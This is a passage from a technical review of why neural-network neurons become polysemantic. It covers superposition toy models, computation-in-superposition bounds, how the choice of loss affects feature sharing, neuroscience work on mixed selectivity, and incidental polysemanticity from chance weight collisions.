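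(*k* − 1) Σᵢ (‖*w*ᵢ‖² − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)².

As before, one part measures how badly the network represents the features and the other measures interference. Kurtosis multiplies only the first part, because an error in a feature's own coefficient is multiplied by *x*ᵢ², which has variance *k* − 1. Interference is multiplied by *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ, the product of two independent features, which has variance 1 whatever the kurtosis. Higher kurtosis therefore increases the penalty for leaving a feature out but not the penalty for overlap.

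Minimising this loss gives, for *k* above 3,

*C*ᵢ = [(*k* − 1)*v*ᵢ/*λ* − 2] / (*k* − 3),

cut off at 0 and 1. The threshold *λ* takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of neurons. A feature gets a fractional share exactly when its importance lies between 2*λ*/(*k* − 1) and *λ*. With *k* = 10, that is anything from 0.22*λ* to *λ*. As *k* falls to 3, the lower limit rises to *λ* and the range disappears.

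In one example, six features with importances 12, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 1 compete for three neurons. With *k* = 10, the formula gives a threshold *λ* of 9, and features with importances between 2 and 9 share dimensions.

| Importance | Capacity, *k* at or below 3 | Capacity, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, four features share two dimensions, and the loss is about 194. Giving each of the top three features its own dimension would result in a loss of 378 on the same data.

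Features that are active less often have higher kurtosis. If a feature is active with probability *p* and its active values are spread evenly on both sides of zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5*p*). It reaches 10 when *p* is 0.18, and sharing becomes possible when *p* is below 0.6. The 0.6 threshold is close to the 4/7 in the worked example, but the two models have different tasks and kinds of features, so the agreement is probably a coincidence.

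A feature that is never exactly zero can also have a kurtosis well above 3 if it is usually small and occasionally very large, so this theory predicts sharing even for some features that are always present. Shi and colleagues note that the threshold of 3 applies to this particular loss. Other networks may have a different threshold or none.

### Features that occur together

So far, every feature has been independent of the others, but real features are not. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear in the same images, and windows and doors tend to appear together in others. Elhage and colleagues tested the two extremes, using features that were always active together and features that never were.

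Features that never occurred together pointed in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes their interference completely. Features that always occurred together were at right angles if there was room. In one network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten features, the features within each group were almost exactly at right angles, and all the overlap was between the groups. When there was less room, features that occurred together were side by side. With even less room, or when features were more common, they merged, and the network kept only their combined strength.

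If features share a direction because they rarely appear together, a neuron along that direction will respond to things from different contexts, such as cat faces and car fronts. This could explain why the things a polysemantic neuron responds to seem so unrelated. One way to test the explanation is to train several networks separately on the same data. They should tend to combine the same features if the statistics of the data determine which features share a direction, and different ones if chance does.

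More realistic data complicates this account. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on text from Wikipedia. Each feature represented one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common ones such as prepositions, and was 1 if the word appeared in a passage and 0 if it didn't. The features were known, as in the original toy model, but the correlations between them came from real text.

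They found that interference between correlated features can improve reconstruction. In the simplest case, two features always have the same value, and both have direction 0.71 in a single dimension. The estimate of the first feature is then 0.5*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂. Half of it is interference, but the estimate is exactly right because *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equal.

The word "Beatles" is a less extreme example. The network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word in the input, but the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the real passages that contained it. Names of the band's members, for instance, raise the estimate for "Beatles", while a negative bias and the ReLU together keep the estimate near zero in most passages that have some of these words but not "Beatles". "December" similarly contributes to the estimate for "Christmas".

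The directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, reflecting how often neighbouring months appear in the same passage. A linear decoder explained 98 percent of the months' variance, although none of their directions were at right angles. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition. In another network, with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a weaker test of linear recovery, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. The test doesn't show that overlap helped the frequent words, because the network had enough dimensions to give each of them nearly its own.

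A network makes more use of helpful interference when it has few dimensions or when training penalises large weights. Storing *n* features separately and filtering out the interference takes *n* directions of length about 1, so the sum of squared weights is about *n*. Exploiting correlations between features can reduce that sum to about *m*, the number of dimensions. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned with a penalty on large weights.

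These results change what we should expect from a shortage of dimensions. If overlapping features are mostly ones that rarely occur together, neurons should respond to unrelated things. If they are mostly related, as in the word clusters, a neuron might respond to several words about music or several months, which few people would call polysemantic. Both kinds of overlap can occur in one layer. Prieto and colleagues say they don't yet have a full account of when each kind dominates. A network that only reconstructs lists of words also leaves out most of what a language model does.

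### Loss and width in language models

The toy models show that training can produce superposition. It is harder to tell whether a shortage of dimensions also shapes large language models, because nobody has a list of their features. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looks for indirect evidence in how a model's loss falls as its width grows.

They gave the features of the reconstruction model different frequencies. In most experiments, the *i*-th most common feature was active with a probability proportional to 1/*i*^α, so a larger α meant a steeper drop from common features to rare ones. They also changed the training rule to control superposition directly. With ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, networks kept roughly as many features as they had dimensions. Networks kept nearly all the features when weight decay was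 reversed so that it pushed every direction towards length 1.

Loss fell with width for different reasons in the two kinds of network. In a network that drops most features, the loss comes from the dropped features, so it depends on how common they are. It follows a power law only if the frequencies do, in which case it falls as 1/*m*^(α−1). In a network that keeps all the features, the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. When many directions are spread out in *m* dimensions, the squared inner product of a typical pair is about 1/*m*. Since interference enters the loss squared, the loss also falls as 1/*m*. This held for a wide range of frequency distributions, and networks with more superposition had a lower loss at the same width. The exponent changed, to about 2(α − 1), only when the frequencies dropped very steeply.

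Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the output head, the final matrix that converts the residual stream into a score for every token. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m*^0.91, with an uncertainty of ±0.04 in the exponent. Published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models imply an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

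The match is only weak evidence that superposition causes the improvement. Larger models in these families are deeper as well as wider, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the loss comes from depth. They also cite an earlier theory that predicts a loss proportional to 1/*m* for a different reason: many parts of a wide network do the same job, and their independent errors average out. That theory applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need.

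They also found that the squared overlaps between token directions in the output head shrink roughly as 1/*m*. Overlaps between random directions shrink at the same rate, so this doesn't show that training arranged the token directions in any particular way. Some overlap is expected, because the head has to fit more than fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions.

A more serious limitation is that the analysis measures only the output head, one matrix at the end of the network, and not the intermediate layers, as Shi and colleagues point out. The head reads from the residual stream, which has no activation function of its own, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence about the MLP neurons that researchers find to be polysemantic.

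The effect of weight decay is also unsettled. It reduced superposition in Liu and colleagues' experiments but encouraged related words to overlap in Prieto and colleagues' experiments. The difference probably comes from the data. A network under pressure to keep its weights small has to drop some features if they are independent, but it can save weight by letting them support one another if they are correlated. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay on data full of correlations, so neither toy model alone is a reliable guide to what weight decay does in language models.

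### Overlapping directions are not yet polysemantic neurons

The main objection to the reconstruction model as an explanation of polysemanticity is that its hidden layer has no neurons in the strict sense. The ReLU acts only on the output, so rotating all the feature directions together changes neither *W*ᵀ*W* nor the network's output. The hidden layer therefore has no privileged basis, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. The loss, the capacities and the phase diagram depend on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, but not on how those directions lie relative to the hidden coordinates.

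As a result, a hidden coordinate in this model can respond to several features whether the network drops the extra features or stores them in shared dimensions. The network that had five common features kept only the two most important, at right angles. It has no superposition among the features it kept, yet in most orientations both coordinates respond to both features. The other network stored four rarer features as two opposite pairs. If the pairs lie along the axes, each coordinate responds to two features, one positively and one negatively. Rotating the pairs by 45 degrees makes each coordinate respond to all four features without changing the loss.

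Superposition guarantees some mixing, but how much depends partly on the geometry. According to Scherlis and colleagues, the reconstruction model tends to split its features into many small groups, with overlap only inside each group. Some orientation then exists in which every coordinate carries just a few features, but the model won't necessarily learn it. In their own quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, so each neuron has to carry many of them.

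The model's usual arrangement, storing two features as opposites, also doesn't carry over easily to real neurons. It requires a hidden value that can be negative, and the output of a ReLU neuron can't be. The 4/7 threshold therefore doesn't apply to a layer of ReLU neurons that rest at zero. In some recent language models, neurons can go strongly negative, so two opposite features could share a neuron, one represented by positive values and the other by negative values.

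The reconstruction model therefore explains why a layer might represent more features than it has dimensions, and which features it will keep. Explaining polysemantic neurons also requires something that makes the neuron axes special, such as the activation function that Elhage and colleagues added to the hidden layer in further toy models. A shortage of dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because neurons can mix features even in networks with enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

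## Neurons that compute several functions, and the role of the loss

The reconstruction model stores features and reads them out, but the neurons of an MLP layer also compute new ones. A shortage of neurons can lead to mixing here too, depending on how rare the features are and how the training loss penalizes errors.

### The absolute-value model

Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the reconstruction model. They gave five neurons ten features of declining importance, trained 1,000 networks at each level of feature rarity, and kept the best network at each level. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron carried a single feature. When they were active 20 to 50 percent of the time, three neurons still carried one feature each, and the other two shared three features. At 8 percent or less, every neuron carried more than one feature, and at 4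 percent or less, each feature used a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each of the ten features can have its own pair if every neuron carries four features.

In that task the hidden ReLU does nothing except limit what the network can store. The researchers therefore gave the network something to compute with it, the absolute value of each feature:

*h* = ReLU(*W*₁*x*)

*y*′ = ReLU(*W*₂*h* + *b*)

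Each feature is active with probability *p*, and its active values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), a clean solution needs two neurons per feature, one for each sign. With three features and six neurons, training found this solution.

The main experiment had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 features cleanly. Training minimised the squared error weighted by importance, and each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before it. The 80 least important features therefore had only about 1 percent of the total importance.

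| Probability that a feature is active | Neurons after training |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | All clean |
| 0.1 | A few slightly mixed |
| 0.03 | A small number highly mixed, carrying features of low importance |
| 0.01 and 0.003 | More of them mixed, and more heavily |
| 0.001 | All highly mixed |

Elhage and colleagues judged how mixed each neuron was by looking at plots. Still, the model reproduces two patterns researchers had seen in real networks. First, clean and mixed neurons occur in the same layer, and the clean ones mostly carry the most important features. Second, many neurons have a large weight for one feature and small weights for a few others, so they look clean at their strongest activations and mixed at weaker ones.

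The quadratic network that Scherlis and colleagues solved also performs a computation, but its output is a sum of squares, which doesn't change when all the feature directions rotate together, so its training doesn't favour putting a feature on one neuron. Rotating the feature directions in the absolute-value model would change its output.

### How one neuron cancels another's interference

Elhage and colleagues traced how one of these networks shares neurons, and found two that work as a team. The first reads two features with very different weights, such as 2 and −½, and writes to their outputs with the reciprocal weights, ½ and 2. Call this neuron *A*:

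*A* = ReLU(2*x*₁ − ½*x*₂)

If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then *A* is 2. The first output receives ½ × 2 = 1, which is correct, but the second receives 2 × 2 = 4 when it should be 0. If only the second feature is present, with value −1, then *A* is ½. The second output is correct, and the first is off by 0.25. The first feature therefore interferes with the second much more than the second interferes with the first.

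The other neuron removes the heavy interference by lowering the second output whenever the first feature is positive. Suppose this neuron is *B* = ReLU(*x*₁) and subtracts 5*B* from the second output. The table shows the outputs after the final ReLU.

| (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Correct outputs | With *A* alone | With *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 4) | (1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0.25, 1) | (0.25, 1) |
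| (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (1.25, 5) | (1.25, 0) |

In the first row, the second output is 4 − 5 = −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. Without that ReLU, the −1 would be an error. The network still misses the second feature when both are present, but that seldom happens if features are rare.

### What shared neurons can compute in principle

Trained examples like this are small. Theorists have asked how far sharing could go, mostly by studying a task called AND, in which a network reports whether two given features, each either on or off, are both on. A single ReLU neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) is 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. With *m* features there are about *m*²/2 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take nearly 500,000 neurons for 1,000 features.

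Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that far fewer neurons can be enough if only a few features are on at a time. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so that it activates when at least two of them are on. To check whether an image contains both dog noses and metal poles, they average all the neurons connected to both features. If both are present, all of these neurons are active. If the image contains dog noses and boats but no poles, only the few that are also connected to boats are active, and the average stays close to 0.

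For a fixed error tolerance and a fixed limit on how many features are on, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log *m*, or roughly as √*m* if the input features are in superposition. Every neuron in this design is heavily polysemantic, because any two features in its random subset activate it.

These results describe growth rates, and the actual numbers can be enormous at realistic sizes. The proof for separate inputs uses a width proportional to (log *m*)⁸ divided by the square of the error tolerance. Shi and colleagues point out that, with logarithms to base 2, (log *m*)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features. A tolerance of 0.1 multiplies that by 100, to about 2.5 trillion. This is more than the 500 billion pairs, so the formula guarantees no saving at this size unless its unstated constant is small.

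Sharing also has limits. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, considered a network that must be able to compute any ordered list of *m*′ ANDs when its weights are set appropriately. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to specify the list. Specifying the order of a million outputs takes about 18.5 million bits. If the network had a single square matrix with one bit per weight, it would need at least 4,300 neurons.

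In general, the network needs on the order of *m*′ log *m*′ bits. With a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, this requires about √(*m*′ log *m*′) neurons, so *n* neurons can compute at most about *n*²/log *n* outputs. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to this limit. A network can store many more features than it can compute, since the number of on-off features that *n* dimensions can store grows exponentially with *n* when few are on at once.

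The design by Hänni and colleagues needs only about √*m* neurons to compute *m*²/2 ANDs. Shi and colleagues explain that this doesn't break the limit because the task is different. Hänni and colleagues fix the list of ANDs in advance as all the pairs, so the weights don't have to specify it. For the same reason, the limit doesn't apply to a network that only ever has to compute one particular function.

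None of these proofs shows that training produces such networks. The designers knew the features and chose the weights by hand, whereas training changes weights in small steps that lower a loss and may reach a quite different solution. The evidence from small trained networks is mixed. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in networks trained on ANDs, but *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that a network trained on all the pairs differed from the sparse design in key ways.

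Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear map can read every pairwise AND from a sufficiently wide layer with *random* weights. This makes it more plausible that training could use shared neurons, because the ANDs are already readable before training starts. But it also means that reading an AND from a trained layer with a probe is weak evidence that the network uses it.

### The compressed-computation dispute

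Three papers co-authored by Stefan Heimersheim show how hard it is to tell whether a trained network computes more functions than it has neurons. In the first, *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to output *x* + ReLU(*x*) for each of 100 rarely active features. A residual connection supplied *x*, leaving the 50 neurons to compute the 100 ReLU functions.

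The obvious solution gives 50 features a neuron each and drops the rest. For a dropped feature, the correct ReLU value is zero half the time and its square averages 1/3 the other half, so the average squared error is 1/6. Averaged over all 100 features, this is 1/12, or about 0.083 per active feature. The trained network had a lower error, and several neurons contributed to each feature. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" instead of computation in superposition because they suspected that it depended less on features being rare than computation in superposition should.

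Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to the residual connection. It carried the features along random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and two such directions typically overlap by about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. Reading one feature therefore picked up a little of every other active feature. The neurons could lower the loss by correcting these errors, so their real target was

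*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where the matrix *M* contains the corrections. When Bhagat and colleagues set *M* to zero, the network no longer beat the clean solution. The advantage grew with the size of *M*'s entries up to about 0.03, then shrank.

Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing term was useful only as a guide, leading training to a good solution that would work without it. They took a network trained with mixing and continued its training with *M* set to zero. Its loss went straight back to that of the clean solution. They could not fully explain how the original network worked. A solution they built by hand from *M* alone beat the clean solution but not the trained network. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single runs without error bars.

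So the neurons in the original network were mixed, but the benefit of mixing was a better fit to an accidental linear term. The third paper, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026), removed the residual connection so that the target was exactly ReLU(*x*). On average, two of the 100 features were active at a time. With squared error, the network computed half the features perfectly and ignored the others, so features did not share neurons even though neurons were scarce and each feature was rarely active.

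### Why squared error did not reward sharing

The smallest version of this task has one neuron and two features, only one of which is active at a time. The network can use the neuron for the first feature alone, or it can compute ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) and send half of the result to each output. The table gives the error on each output when the active feature equals 1.

| Solution | Errors, feature 1 active | Errors, feature 2 active | Total squared error | Total fourth power |
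|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature dropped | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron shared | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1 | ¼ |

Squared error is the same for both solutions, but the fourth power of the error strongly favours sharing because it penalises one large error more than several small ones.

The same argument works for 100 features and 50 neurons. When a single feature is active and positive, the output is that feature's value times one column of a 100 × 100 matrix, and the ideal matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Because only 50 neurons produce the outputs, the matrix has a rank of at most 50, and any such matrix differs from the ideal one by a total squared error of at least 50. The clean solution, which drops 50 features, has an error of exactly 50, so sharing neurons can at best match it on these inputs.

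The absolute-value network did share neurons under squared error, probably because its final ReLU removes negative interference, as in the reconstruction model. The compressed-computation network's outputs are plain weighted sums, so interference of either sign counts as error. An MLP block in a transformer also adds plain weighted sums to the residual stream, but activation functions in later blocks can filter out some of the interference, so it is unclear which toy network is the better guide to transformers.

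When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the same network using the average fourth power of the error as the loss, it computed all 100 features about equally well. They measured how unequal the errors were by dividing their standard deviation across features by their mean. This ratio was 0.999 with squared error, but between 0.028 and 0.046 with every higher exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8. The effect is therefore not specific to the fourth power, and squared error is right at the boundary between unequal and nearly equal errors.

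In the new solution, each feature activated 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron responded to 10 to 12 features. The weights from a feature to its own neurons averaged 0.34, and those to all other neurons were slightly negative, so the ReLU kept those neurons at zero. The output weights recovered the features from these overlapping sets of neurons. When the researchers moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature, so the set of active neurons identifies the feature.

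The network's outputs were also too small, at about 0.81 times their correct value, which reduces the interference that an active feature causes in all the inactive ones. The network's fourth-power loss was still about 28 times lower than the clean solution's.

It hardly mattered which features shared a neuron. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the learned sets with random ones, adjusted so that no two features shared many neurons, the best design's loss was only 1.12 times the trained network's. The features in this experiment are independent, so a neuron that serves 11 of them responds to 11 unrelated things. Networks with 1,000 features and 500 neurons also spread their errors evenly, but the researchers did not check whether these networks used the same mechanism.

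A second trained example is the small ReLU network in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026), whose task was to output which few tokens of a large vocabulary were active. It also seemed to assign each token a sparse set of neurons, but Gibson does not yet have a complete explanation of the network.

### Cross-entropy and neurons that fire alone

Language models usually train on cross-entropy loss rather than squared errors or fourth powers. This loss is −ln *q* when the model gives probability *q* to the token that comes next. Bricken and colleagues argue that it produces polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible.

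They had hoped to prevent superposition by making activations sparse. At the extreme, they trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This kept features from being spread over combinations of neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They give no counts for this result, but they explain it with an example.

In a toy model, a single neuron is either on or off. The input always contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each is followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but can only give each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3 when the neuron is off. The average loss is then ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model can always narrow the next token down to two, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. The mixed neuron therefore gives a lower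 loss, even though later layers can't tell A from B.

In general, cross-entropy equals the uncertainty about the next token minus the information the neuron provides, and an on-off neuron provides the most information when it is on half the time. A neuron for one of four equally common features is on a quarter of the time, so responding to a second feature as well brings it to half and lowers the loss.

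The rule also shows when the argument fails. Suppose A becomes more common while the other three remain equally common with each other. The table compares a neuron that is on only for A with one that is on for A and B. It also gives the expected squared error for a model that outputs one number per token and should output 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest.

| Frequency of A | Cross-entropy, A only | Cross-entropy, A and B | Squared error, A only | Squared error, A and B |
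|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

With cross-entropy, the mixed neuron is better until A makes up 40 percent of inputs, and the clean neuron is better above that. With squared error, the two tie when all four features are equally common, and the clean neuron is better whenever A is more common than the others. Bricken and colleagues likewise say that squared error may not favour mixing. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found toy models that they could make more monosemantic without increasing the loss.

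The argument is stronger for real models because few features of language are present close to 40 percent of the time. With 1,000 equally common features, a neuron that is on for only one would provide 0.008 units of information, compared with 0.69 for a neuron that is on for half of them.

The example still depends on a shortage, because four features have to share two states, on and off. If the layer had four neurons, each feature could have its own, the loss would be zero, and mixing would bring no benefit. The example therefore shows that cross-entropy can favour a vague signal about several features over a precise signal about one when the layer doesn't have room for every feature. It doesn't show that cross-entropy causes mixing when there is enough room.

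Cross-entropy can also favor sharing when neurons can be active at the same time. For example, two on-off neurons can represent the same four features if the first is on for A and B and the second is on for A and C. Each feature then has its own combination of states, so a linear readout followed by a softmax can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. One clean neuron for A and another for B would leave C and D indistinguishable, with a loss of ½ ln 2, or about 0.35. With squared error and a linear readout, no solution does better than the clean neurons.

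Bricken and colleagues conclude that architectural changes can't produce a fully monosemantic language model, but their example supports only the narrower claim that forcing activations to be sparse is not enough if features still outnumber neurons. A real MLP layer is also many steps away from the next-token prediction, so the loss acts on its neurons only indirectly.

### Mixing that makes later computation easier

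In the explanations so far, mixing is a way to cope with having too few neurons. The neuroscientists Fusi, Miller and Rigotti argued in a 2016 article, *Why neurons mix*, that mixing is useful in itself, building on a 2013 study of monkeys by Rigotti and colleagues.

Suppose an animal sees a colour, *a*, and a shape, *b*, each either 0 or 1, and should respond only if exactly one of them is 1. If one neuron carries only *a* and another carries only *b*, no threshold on a weighted sum of the two gives the right answer. Adding a third neuron that carries *a* + *b* doesn't help, because a later layer could already compute that sum. But if the third neuron is *c* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), which is active only when both are 1, the answer is *a* + *b* − 2*c*.

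With the two clean neurons, the four combinations of colour and shape lie in a plane, and a linear readout can produce 14 of the 16 ways to sort them into two groups. The nonlinear neuron moves one combination out of the plane, so the readout can produce all 16. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (2014), the number of classifications a linear readout can produce grows exponentially with the dimension of the activity.

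According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the 2013 study, neural activity in the prefrontal cortex reached the highest dimension the task allowed once the researchers had enlarged the recorded population by resampling. A simulated population of clean neurons with matching noise stayed below that maximum.

Orhan and Ma objected in 2015 that mixing can make the original quantities harder to recover. Shi and colleagues describe their model as one in which neurons average the responses to two stimuli, with weights that can't be negative. For example, if one neuron carries 0.7*a* + 0.3*b* and another carries 0.3*a* + 0.7*b*, each with the same amount of independent noise, then *a* is estimated as 1.75 times the first minus 0.75 times the second. That estimate has 1.75² + 0.75², or about 3.6, times the noise variance of a neuron that carries only *a*. In Orhan and Ma's comparisons, mixing did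 more damage than halving the strength of the neurons' responses.

The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of mixing and different goals. Averaging is linear, so it doesn't let a later layer compute anything it couldn't compute from the unmixed inputs. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit tasks that need a function of the stimuli instead of the stimuli themselves. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (2020) found that codes with some nonlinear mixing were almost always more reliable and efficient than codes with none. Orhan and Ma also left out readouts with a threshold, such as the ReLU with a negative bias that filters interference in the toy models.

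High-dimensional activity is most useful to a brain that may have to learn many different tasks. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* recorded 376 neurons while macaques learned a single task like the one above, with colours and shapes, and the dimension of the activity fell as they learned. Mixing may also arise for reasons unrelated to any benefit. A reservoir is a type of network whose internal connections are typically random and fixed. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9 percent of the units in a simulated reservoir responded to combinations of task variables.

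For artificial networks, this proposal predicts mixed neurons even in layers with more neurons than input features. But many of them would be mixed in a different sense from the cat-and-car neuron. The neuron *c* responds to one combination of colour and shape, and if that combination counts as a feature, *c* is monosemantic. The cat-and-car neuron, by contrast, responds to either one alone. Neurons with random weights can do the same, and the theorem about random layers shows that a later layer could still read combinations of features from them. The proposal so far lacks evidence that trained image or language models mix unrelated features for this reason.

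## Chance overlaps and equally good solutions in training

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a layer has room for every feature and gains nothing from combining them. Experiments on small networks show two ways this can happen. Two features may by chance start out strongest on the same neuron and stay there. A network may also have several solutions with the same loss, some with polysemantic neurons and some without, and a setting such as the learning rate may determine which one training reaches.

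### How features settle on neurons

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "incidental polysemanticity" for mixing that starts with a chance overlap. A preliminary report by the same group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the mechanism in an autoencoder much like the reconstruction model of Elhage and colleagues, except that it has at least as many hidden neurons as features and each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1.

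If that feature is *i*, the hidden layer's state is the direction *w*ᵢ, and the network's estimate of any feature *j* is ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ). Training minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is a small constant *λ* times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. Writing *w*ᵢₖ for the weight of feature *i* on neuron *k*, the loss is

Σᵢ [(1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)² + *λ* Σₖ |*w*ᵢₖ|].

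Leaving out constant factors, gradient descent changes *w*ᵢ at the rate

(1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖²)*w*ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)*w*ⱼ − *λ* sign(*w*ᵢ).

Each term acts as a force on *w*ᵢ. Feature benefit, (1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖²)*w*ᵢ, lengthens the vector until its length is 1. Interference pushes it away from any other feature direction that is less than 90 degrees from it. The L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero with the same strength, regardless of its size.

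The weights start as small random numbers, so every feature begins with a little weight on every neuron. Interference is weak at this stage, because the directions barely overlap. Feature benefit increases a weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, so a weight grows only if its absolute value is above the threshold

*θ* = *λ*/(1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖²).

Suppose *λ* is 0.01 and ‖*w*ᵢ‖² is 0.9, which puts the threshold at 0.1. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. As the small weights disappear, ‖*w*ᵢ‖² gets closer to 1, which raises the threshold and eliminates larger weights. The gap between any two surviving weights widens throughout. Eventually only one weight is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

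### Why overlaps of opposite sign survive

Suppose "dog" and "aeroplane" both have their largest starting weight on the same neuron. Once the other weights have gone, this is the only neuron they share, and what happens next depends on the signs of the two remaining weights.

If the two weights have the same sign, the inner product is positive, and each feature wrongly raises the estimate of the other. Both weights then shrink, and the smaller one shrinks faster. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, interference reduces the larger at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.096 and the smaller at 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.144. At least one of them soon drops to zero, and another neuron has to represent that feature.

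If the signs are opposite, the inner product is negative and the ReLU on the output turns it into zero. The two features cause each other no error, so training doesn't push them apart. The neuron ends up at about 1 for dogs and −1 for aeroplanes.

This result is exactly as good as giving each feature its own neuron. The reconstruction is equally accurate, and the L1 penalty is the same because each feature still activates one neuron at full strength. Gradually moving a feature to an unused neuron would temporarily increase the penalty. Halfway through the move, the feature would have a weight of 0.71 on each of the two neurons and a penalty of 1.41*λ* instead of *λ*.

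### How many neurons end up mixed

The expected number of these collisions follows from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem, in which a small group of people is surprisingly likely to include two with the same birthday. With *m* neurons, two given features have their largest weight on the same neuron with probability 1/*m*. In half of these cases the signs are opposite. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of surviving collisions is

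*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/(2*m*) ≈ *n*²/(4*m*).

For 256 features and 1,024 neurons, this gives 65,536/4,096 = 16 mixed neurons, even though the layer has four neurons for every feature. The table shows how the prediction changes with width.

| Neurons | Expected mixed neurons | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 1 | 0.006% |

The researchers trained the autoencoder with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of mixed neurons fell in proportion to 1/*m*, as predicted, and the factor of ¼ was also fairly accurate. The formula assumes that the weight that starts largest always wins, but they could not prove this for all three forces acting together.

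*Incidental polysemanticity* argues that adding neurons is an unrealistic solution, since collisions continue until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features. A layer with a million features would need hundreds of billions of neurons to avoid them all. But the share of mixed neurons becomes small with far fewer neurons. For *n* features and *m* neurons, the share is about (*n*/2*m*)², which depends only on the ratio of features to neurons, and four neurons per feature reduce it to under 2 percent. Chance collisions could therefore account for a large part of a layer's mixed neurons only if the layer has about as many neurons as features.

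*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar condition in a proof about sparse autoencoders, the networks that dictionary learning usually relies on. With at least *n*² neurons, each of *n* features almost certainly has a separate neuron that favours it from the start. So *n*² neurons are enough in that setting, though fewer might also work.

The report on incidental polysemanticity also proposes a remedy that takes less compute. One could duplicate a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies so that the network's output stays the same, add a little noise to each copy's incoming weights, and resume training. Each copy might then come to represent one of the features. The researchers had not tested this idea. It might well fail in their own autoencoder, because neither the error nor the penalty is lower when features have separate neurons.

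### What the result depends on

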